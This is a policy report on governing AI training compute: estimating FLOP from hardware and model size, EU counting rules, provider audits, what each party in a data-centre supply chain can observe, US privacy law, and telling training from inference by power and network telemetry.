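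*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends estimating both the total computation and its rate, in FLOP/s. Two customers could each have performed 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of 10²⁶, at 34 per cent utilisation, one using 38,000 H100s for a month and the other using 3,100 for a year. At the same pace, the first would reach 10²⁶ in another two months and the second in another two years.

The rate also helps when a customer starts a training run with one provider and moves to another partway through. Neither provider's total reaches the threshold, but each can see that the customer had enough chips to reach it. A large inference service can have an equally high rate, so the provider would still have to find out whether the customer was training a model.

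### Counting from the model

A developer can also estimate training compute without looking at the chips. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, the software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

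FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters. The formula also omits the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation, even though about 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

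Inference takes only two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens a day would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reach a total of 10²⁶ in 50 days.

Counting from the model and counting from the hardware usually produce similar estimates. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two differed by at most a factor of two, even though some of the inputs were guesses. Among 23 pairs of estimates in Epoch AI's data, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4. That is close enough for research, but it can leave it unclear whether a developer near a threshold has crossed it. Erben and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. If the estimates are 0.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10²⁶, below a threshold of 10²⁶, while the ordinary average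 is 1.05 × 10²⁶, above it.

For regulation, they prefer counting from the hardware. This approach is simple, works for any training method, and does not require the developer to reveal the model's design or dataset size. A provider could also check the main inputs. However, it cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chips, so a rule that exempts certain techniques would be hard to apply. It also misses work on other companies' hardware, for example when a developer pays for the outputs of a competitor's model and trains on them.

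Hardware failures complicate record-keeping more than they affect the estimate of compute used. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

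Using both methods makes a false report harder to sustain. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent and 16-bit precision, those chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer declared that total but its provider had billed for twice as many days, the chips must have run at much lower utilisation than assumed or also done other work. An auditor could then ask for the utilisation logs.

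### Which work belongs to a run

Applying either formula requires deciding what to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In its guidelines, which are not binding on developers, the European Commission interprets cumulative compute as all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The table compares the Commission's rules with those that Erben and colleagues recommend.

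| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Count under the general rule | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | Does not count | Usually does not count |
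| Exploratory or failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Do not count | Do not count |

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and fine-tunes a model on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The same reasoning would apply to the low-scoring attempts in reinforcement learning.

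Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data because a developer can reuse them for other models, much like text written by people. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys them. This aim is reasonable, but excluding synthetic data would leave out a growing part of the work that improves models. The Commission's rule covers that work but creates other problems. A developer that buys private data may not know how much compute went into them, and read literally, the exemption for public data would let a developer lower its count by publishing its own data.

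Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10²⁴ on private synthetic data, 1.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on experiments. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. Under the rules of Erben and colleagues it is 8.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The cloud company can see only that its chips are in use, so it would record all 3.05 × 10²⁵.

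Counting the compute used in failed runs takes some judgement. If a developer abandons a run and starts again with a better design, the Commission does not count the abandoned run, because it informed the developer but was not part of the new model's training. If the developer resumes from an old checkpoint, the training up to that checkpoint counts, because the new model builds on it. Compute used between the checkpoint and a crash contributed nothing to the model, so the general rule suggests leaving it out, but the hardware records will include it unless someone subtracts it.

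The count can change much more when a model is built from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "parent". The Commission does not count the training of the parent, so a capable student may have a low total. But when a developer combines the parameters of several models, the Commission counts the training of all of them, so combining ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would give a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. In their main discussion, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, and they acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute. Their annex instead adds up the compute used to train each of the models being combined.

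Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. An estimate based on allocated hardware may fall outside this margin. If it assumes 34 per cent utilisation, it is within the margin only when true utilisation is between 24 and 44 per cent, but utilisation typically ranges from 20 to 60 per cent.

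### How much goes to experiments

Excluding experiments leaves a large part of a developer's compute out of the count. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the research and development spending and 7 per cent of all its compute spending. The rest of the research and development budget paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

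The spending totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted $2 billion for 2024. The inference figure presumably leaves out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models.

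Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each model's final run. It assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, those ranges would correspond to 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range for the video model Sora Turbo was wider, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The final runs' one-tenth share of research and development spending is therefore approximate, but they would have to cost five times the estimate to make up half of that spending.

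Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the spending that the companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange with the estimated cost of their models. Final runs made up 12.3 per cent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. A rough estimate for one video model makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is a low estimate because the research and development total still includes research spending on those models.

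These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging, whereas developers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If the chips in OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilisation of those in its other research, the final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP, compared with 10 per cent of the spending.

Reinforcement learning makes the conversion less certain, because its inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. A provider that applied a standard 34 per cent utilisation to a long reinforcement-learning run could overstate the run's FLOP several times over.

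The proportions may have changed since 2024, especially as OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But unless final training runs now use most of a developer's compute, its total will be many times larger than the amount that counts towards any one model.

### Auditing what a provider supplied

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these calculations in "compute provisioning audits". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, might one day let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if the company agreed to limit how much compute it sold to customers outside the United States. The audits would check whether the company kept to that limit.

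The cloud company would first collect its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, along with any measurements of utilisation or power. It would then apply the formula to each job. Where it had not measured utilisation, it could use a standard assumption or infer the work from the power draw. It would add up the FLOP for each customer's jobs and check the total against the accelerator-hours billed. Twice a year, it would report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

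Suppose a customer rented 8,000 H100s for 90 days, with a measured utilisation of 38 per cent, and another 4,000 for 60 days without measuring utilisation. At 16-bit precision, the larger job comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company assumes a standard utilisation of 34 per cent for the smaller job, which gives 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reports a total of 3.0 × 10²⁵. The bills for the two jobs should add up to 23 million accelerator-hours.

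The standard assumption about utilisation affects whether customers share measurements. If it is 34 per cent, a customer that achieves 50 per cent and shares no measurements gets about 47 per cent more compute than the report shows. A regulator could set the assumption at 60 per cent instead, which would give customers with lower utilisation a reason to let the provider measure it.

Counting each customer's total compute suits a limit on how much a provider may sell, because how the customer used the chips does not matter. It is much less precise as a check on a single training run. OpenAI's total for 2024, for example, would have included its experiments and inference, and its compute spending was about 14 times the estimated cost of all its final training runs together. A total below a threshold shows that none of the customer's runs with that provider exceeded it, but if the total is above,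 the auditor has to find out how much went into one model.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the likely effectiveness of these audits as medium and call them relatively invasive, so they suggest auditing only customers who are in places with a high risk of prohibited uses and who exceed a certain number of GPU-hours per quarter. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, and the providers would have to share information to notice.

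The audits also depend on the cloud company's own records, and the company has an interest in keeping both its customers and its supply of chips. An auditor could compare the reports with the size of the company's fleet. In the first half of a year, 20,000 H100s provide about 87 million accelerator-hours. If the bills cover 60 million, the chips should have been idle, under maintenance or in the company's own use for the other 27 million. The company would need to explain a high power draw during those hours. A developer that trains on its own chips may not bill itself, so an auditor would have to rely on its scheduler's logs.

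Reports twice a year come too late to stop a 90-day training run. A run that starts on 1 January ends on 31 March, three months before the first reporting period ends. To enforce a cap during the run, the provider would need a running total of the compute used, which it could calculate each day from its existing billing records.

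## Who can see how a cluster is used

An auditor who relies only on a cloud company's own figures cannot tell whether the company left something out. The suppliers of a cluster's chips, building, electricity and network connection also learn something about it. The table shows what each can usually see, though contracts and national laws differ.

| Observer | Sees by default | Could also collect | Cannot see | Reason to report |
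|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything about its own work | A FLOP count for each model | Other developers' work | Little, unless a law requires it |
| Compute provider | Customer, chips, hours, power, network traffic | How busy each chip is | Code and data that the customer encrypts | Little, since the developer pays it |
| Landlord | Tenant, power supply, deliveries | Power use of each room | What the chips are doing | Little, since the tenant pays it |
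| Chip designer | Its direct buyers | Location and activity of chips, through software | Who rents the chips, and for what | Export controls |
| Electricity supplier | Power that the site draws | More frequent readings | Type of chip, type of work | Grid planning, but nothing to do with AI |
| Network carrier | Volume, timing and addresses of outside traffic | Longer records | Traffic inside the cluster | Legal orders |
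| Government | Permits, company filings, imports | Whatever the law lets it demand | Use that nobody reports | Often has to keep company data confidential |
| Outside analysts | Buildings, public documents | Satellite images, interviews | Which computations run | Strong, since they publish for a living |

The developer has the most complete records, including its code, training data and scheduler logs. But *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that developers may report unreliably because they have growing incentives to obscure what they do. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, the security of their models and the results of safety tests, but it did not specify how anyone would verify the reports.

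### What a compute provider records

*Governing Through the Cloud* divides a provider's data into five categories, based on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small companies.

| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of machine, hours held | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
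| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing the work itself, which probably slows it down |
| Node measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing the work itself, which probably slows it down |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A customer's identity is the easiest to fake. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) lists ways to do it, including stolen documents, shell companies and accounts that somebody else has already verified. Very large customers are easier to check because there are few of them. A provider could commission an intelligence report on a customer's ultimate owners, as banks do with risky clients.

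Billing records are the hardest to fake because the provider creates them. Providers usually don't split an accelerator between customers, so each accelerator-hour belongs to one account. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that a provider would notice a customer big enough to perform 10²⁶ operations. At the time, anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and fewer than a dozen developers worked at the largest scale. A 60-day run of that size needed about 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. The bill would be between $104 million and $207 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, which is still too much for a provider to overlook.

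Cluster and node measurements give a provider some indication of what a customer's chips did, which a bill does not. To mislead the provider, the customer would have to make the chips behave differently, for example by adding pointless calculations or delaying traffic between nodes. How much computing time this wastes depends on how well the provider can tell one kind of work from another.

If a customer rents whole machines and controls all the software on them, the provider may not be able to read node measurements and may have to rely on power draw and network traffic. Some node measurements could also reveal details of the customer's data, so providers would have to say in their terms what they collect and why.

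Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code and data. Lu compared the terms of the three largest cloud companies in 2025. Amazon does not access customers' content without their consent, and discloses it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser. They let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, although it must also follow its security measures, which include encryption. Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own encryption keys.

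These promises concern content. Microsoft, for example, treats addresses and payment details as a separate kind of data, and all three companies need usage records to bill customers. A provider could therefore estimate how much compute a customer uses without breaking its promise about content, but it has no commercial reason to give the estimate to a regulator. Providers already share records with other companies to prevent fraud, and with governments when the law compels them, so a legal duty to report would probably achieve more than asking them to report voluntarily.

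### What confidential computing hides

Encryption normally protects data while a computer stores or sends it, but the chip has to decrypt the data to calculate with it, and whoever controls the machine could read it then. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's, cannot read. NVIDIA's H100 has one, as do server processors from AMD and Intel. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell confidential computing services.

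Before sending anything secret, the customer requests an attestation from the chip, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it has loaded. If the statement matches what the customer expects, the customer sends the decryption key to the protected environment. The provider cannot read the code, the training data or the model's parameters.

The cloud provider can still see that the customer holds 20,000 chips, how long it has held them, how much power they draw and how much traffic passes between them. Node measurements may become less detailed, because precise readings from inside a chip can reveal information about the calculation.

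The same signatures could let a developer prove claims about its work to a regulator. Suppose the two agree on a safety test. The developer runs it in the protected environment, and the chip signs a statement that the test ran on a particular model and produced a particular score. The regulator learns the score without seeing the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a developer might also prove whether it used a particular dataset, and it cites early work on proving how much compute a training run consumed. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and one scheme for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

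A proof of this kind covers only the work the developer chose to run under it. It might show that a run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but it would not rule out further training by the developer on other chips.

### When the provider is not independent

A provider can give a regulator the most useful evidence when it is a separate company from the developer and rents out part of its fleet. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own or their parents' chips, accounted for just over half of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Most of the same data exist for these clusters, but the company that a regulator would want to check holds them, and managers who wanted to hide a run would be in charge of the people who keep the logs.

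*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a developer should not escape a provider's duties by classifying its use as internal. This would give regulators a right to the records of in-house clusters, but the records would still come from only one company. The 2023 US order instead required the owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. This information covers a cluster's capacity but not how it was used.

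A provider that rents a whole building to a developer learns very little from the bill about how the developer uses it. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, enough for 30 runs of 10²⁶. The contract covers every chip for every hour, whether Anthropic does one huge run, thousands of experiments or nothing. The provider would have to use power and network measurements to learn more. SpaceXAI, the provider, also competes with Anthropic, so it might be more willing than most to report a breach, though it would risk losing a great deal of rent.

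A provider that owns part of a developer can measure as much as any other provider, but it has less motive to report. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they profit when these developers advance quickly. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the incentives to collude on false reports are unusually strong where provider and developer are partners or the same firm. It suggests extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Whistleblowers matter most for in-house clusters, where an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false.

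### The building, the power supply and the network

Many providers rent space in someone else's buildings. The landlord supplies electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the machines. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how much power it has contracted for, and can record deliveries and visitors. It usually has to measure each tenant's electricity use for billing. It has no access to the machines and little reason to upset a tenant that may occupy the whole building.

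The law can require landlords to report. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, an EU directive obliges owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report installed power, energy use, and incoming and outgoing data traffic. 360 Blackwell Ultra chips alone can draw that much power, so the duty would cover any cluster large enough for frontier training. But the EU collects these figures to monitor energy use, and they do not show whether a data centre trains models or hosts websites.

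An electricity supplier reads a meter that neither the developer nor the provider controls, which makes the reading a useful check on their records. Converting it into operations is difficult without knowing the chips. Suppose a site draws a steady 28 megawatts for 30 days. If the chips account for half of that, the site could hold 20,000 H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, or 10,000 Blackwell Ultras. At the density of the 100-megawatt site that NVIDIA describes, it could hold about 11,200 Rubin chips. With 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the work done in those 30 days would be:

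- 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s
- 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations on Blackwell Ultras
- 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations on Rubin chips

The same electricity bill could therefore reflect compute totals that differ by a factor of five, some above 10²⁶ and some below. An owner with its own gas turbines would also use more electricity than its meter records.

A network carrier sees how much data enters and leaves the site, when, and which addresses send and receive it. Encryption normally hides the content. The heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same cluster, so the carrier never handles it. Large technology companies also run their own fibre-optic networks, so there may be no independent carrier to ask. Some governments already require communications companies to keep records of customers' activity for a fixed period, so carriers are used to keeping such records.

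### What NVIDIA can see

A chip designer knows its direct buyers, but its chips often pass through server makers and resellers before they are used. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an opt-in GPU monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that lets it track some chips once they are in use. NVIDIA said at the time that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, so what it can see depends on software that customers install.

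A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent reads the GPUs' power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent cannot change settings, and NVIDIA has published its code so that customers can check what it collects. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also performs an attestation daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and NVIDIA compares them with the expected values to confirm that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. The service does not offer this check for H100s.

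The service can also estimate a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The method is about as accurate as locating a computer by its IP address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters.

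On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the aim is to combat smuggling. US officials will be able to use the results when they audit exports, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). NVIDIA also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

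Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. If all were Blackwell Ultras, 100,000 would provide as much compute as about 250,000 H100s, little more than 1 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase the number of chips covered, but it does not apply to American cloud companies, and NVIDIA cannot monitor Google's TPUs.

The service could in principle help enforce a limit on training as well as find smuggled chips, although this is an inference and no source proposes it. NVIDIA receives each chip's utilisation, which is missing from most estimates of compute, without having to ask for a provider's bills. However, NVIDIA would have to learn from the provider which customer was using each chip. A dishonest operator might also be able to alter the utilisation figures, because the operator controls the machine on which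 the agent runs and NVIDIA describes signatures only for the check on a chip's configuration.

### Governments and outside analysts

Governments mostly depend on companies to tell them how clusters are used. New American rules have made exporters collect more of this information. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to chips came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from evading export restrictions by using chips in third countries.

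Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government can learn who uses a data centre abroad, but not what they compute there.

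Malaysia plans to collect physical data instead. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Having both figures would help because the number and type of chips would remove most of the fivefold uncertainty in the electricity example.

Outside analysts such as Epoch AI work from satellite images, permits, company filings and press reports. They have strong reasons to publish and do not depend on rent from developers, so they can expose a large data centre that its owner has not declared. Their estimates of what is inside are much rougher. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind spans a wide range.

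### Whether the law allows a closer look

A government might order providers to decrypt their customers' data to find out what a model is for, and not just how much compute it used. Lu argues that in the United States such an order could violate two constitutional amendments.

The Fourth Amendment bars the government from unreasonable searches. It does not normally restrict a company that examines customers' files for its own purposes, but a company that the law compels to search may count as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. By the same reasoning, a provider could report a dangerous training run it already knew about without becoming an agent. A duty to inspect every large run would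 be harder to defend, because there is no public sign that providers already examine the models their customers train.

A customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, and points to recent Supreme Court decisions that gave mobile-phone data strong protection. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no such expectation, because it resembles writing in a foreign language. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. They also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

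Usage records have much weaker protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no right to privacy in the numbers they dialled, because callers had given those numbers to a telephone company that recorded them for business reasons. Lu concludes that records of the compute a customer bought and used would probably be treated the same way.

Lu's second argument concerns the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to express something. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date of a training run and the compute it took. Whether a model could help with cyberattacks is a matter of judgement, so courts would apply a stricter test to a duty to report on that. Lu believes a duty to write decryption software would probably fail, because it would force providers to contradict their promises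 about privacy.

This part of the argument is weaker. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and the main decisions in favour of encryption software concerned academics who wanted to publish it. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts ruled on it.

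Supporters of compute governance reply that regulators do not need the encrypted data. Heim and Egan recommend relying on chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are connected, all of which a provider knows from the customer's order. These data are enough to enforce a limit on a customer's total compute, but not a cap on a single model's compute, and they do not help enforce rules about training data or dangerous capabilities. Lu accepts that regulators will achieve less if they receive less information.

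Node measurements fall between billing records and encrypted content. The argument from *Smith v. Maryland* is strongest for records that a provider already keeps for its own business. If a law made providers start measuring how busy each chip is, customers could argue that the government had ordered the surveillance. A regulator that wanted to avoid this dispute would have to rely mainly on billing records.

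### Trade secrets

Even simple usage data can be valuable to a competitor. If a developer's main job grows from 5,000 chips to 40,000, a large training run has probably begun. Usage data also indicate how much compute went into the model, and traffic between the chips may give clues to its design. The problem is worst when the compute provider is also a competitor. SpaceXAI, for example, could learn something about Anthropic's plans from power use at Colossus 1.

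Foreign developers may also fear that governments will gain access to their data. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request, and in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and Egan expect that intrusive rules would provoke a backlash from the industry and make American providers less attractive. Customers could then move to countries with looser rules, where the regulator could not see how they use compute.

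Regulators can reduce the risk by asking for less detail. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers keep the detailed records and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and Egan propose that a provider keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. If the provider passed on only these warnings, a regulator could follow a run towards a cap of 10²⁶ operations without receiving daily figures. In a run that reached the cap at a steady rate over 90 days, the regulator would receive the first warning on day 45, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the second on day 72, at 8 × 10²⁵, which would leave it 18 days to act. The provider would still hold the daily figures, so this arrangement protects a developer from leaks at the regulator but not from a provider that competes with it.

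## Telling training from other work

A customer's chips can use the same amount of compute to train one model, run thousands of experiments or answer questions from the public. Applying a rule that covers only training therefore also requires finding out what the chips were doing. Workload classification means inferring this from measurements.

*Governing Through the Cloud* divides AI work into design (experiments), training (pre-training), enhancement (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and deployment (inference for users). A provider also has to recognise non-AI work, such as graphics and scientific simulations, because it can run on the same chips.

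### How the patterns differ

The table compares typical patterns for three kinds of work, though all of them have exceptions.

| Signal | Large pre-training run | Inference for customers | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Tens of thousands on one task | A few dozen per copy of the model, with many copies | From one chip to a whole supercomputer |
| Load over a day | Nearly constant | Rises and falls with demand | Often steady until the calculation ends |
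| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular, across the cluster | Mostly within each copy of the model | Depends on the problem, but can be heavy and regular |
| Traffic with the outside | Little | Constant requests and answers | Little |
| Power from second to second | Rises and falls in a regular cycle | Irregular | Regular if the program repeats a cycle |

No single signal is enough to tell training from other work. A weather simulation can keep thousands of chips busy for days with little outside traffic. A company that uses a model to summarise millions of stored documents is running inference, but at a constant rate and with no users waiting.

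Power draw rises and falls regularly during training because the chips use less power while they exchange results at the end of each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a cycle that repeats about once a second. The chips calculate for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent for the rest. Inference software keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, so its power draw has no steady rhythm.

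A sensor on a single chip can pick up more detail. Training involves a forward pass, in which the model processes text, a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The chip's power briefly dips during the update, probably because the update spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

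### From declaration to follow-up

*Governing Through the Cloud* outlines how a provider could use such signals. The provider first lists its hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs or simulates known workloads on each and records the measurements. It then either sets simple thresholds or trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

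Suppose a customer asks for 20,000 accelerators for 60 days. The provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for, and the customer declares that it will use them to serve a chatbot. Over the first week, the load is almost the same day and night, data flows regularly between machines across the whole cluster, and very little traffic leaves the site. This pattern fits pre-training much better than serving a chatbot.

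The provider would then investigate before reporting anything. It could look at more detailed measurements and ask the customer for an explanation. The launch may be late, for example, and the customer may be using the chips for something else until then. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends follow-up especially where the classifier's confidence is low. The customer's declaration makes investigating easier because the provider can test one specific claim instead of guessing among every possible use.

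### Ten training runs among 10,000 workloads

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites an encouraging result from 2022, in which researchers trained classifiers that could tell ten model architectures apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds measurements of more than 3,000 workloads. The task did not include separating training from inference.

There are other reasons the result may not hold in a commercial cloud. In most research of this kind, the researchers ran the workloads themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They also tested few hardware configurations and scales. Even if the accuracy did hold, an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

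A provider might run 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are training runs that the law requires it to report. If its classifier recognises 95 per cent of reportable runs and correctly clears 95 per cent of everything else, it will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs and about 500 of the other 9,990 workloads. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms will be correct, so the provider will have to investigate more than 50 workloads for each reportable run it finds. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 per cent of the workloads correctly.

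Filtering by scale removes most false alarms before the classifier runs. A customer with 100 chips cannot complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, and the provider already knows from its bills how many chips each customer holds. The table assumes that all 10 reportable runs pass the filter.

| Workloads left after filtering | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
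|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no filter) | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

With 100 workloads left, the provider could investigate every alarm by hand. However, a developer could evade the filter by dividing a large run among several accounts that each look small.

A second test also helps. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the 500 false alarms to 25 and keep 9 of the true ones. In practice it would probably help less, because a workload that isn't training but resembles it in one measurement may well resemble it in another.

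### Readings from the chip and its power cable

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the distinction between training and inference in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used NVIDIA's management software to take nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature, memory use and chip utilisation. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 65 scientific calculations.

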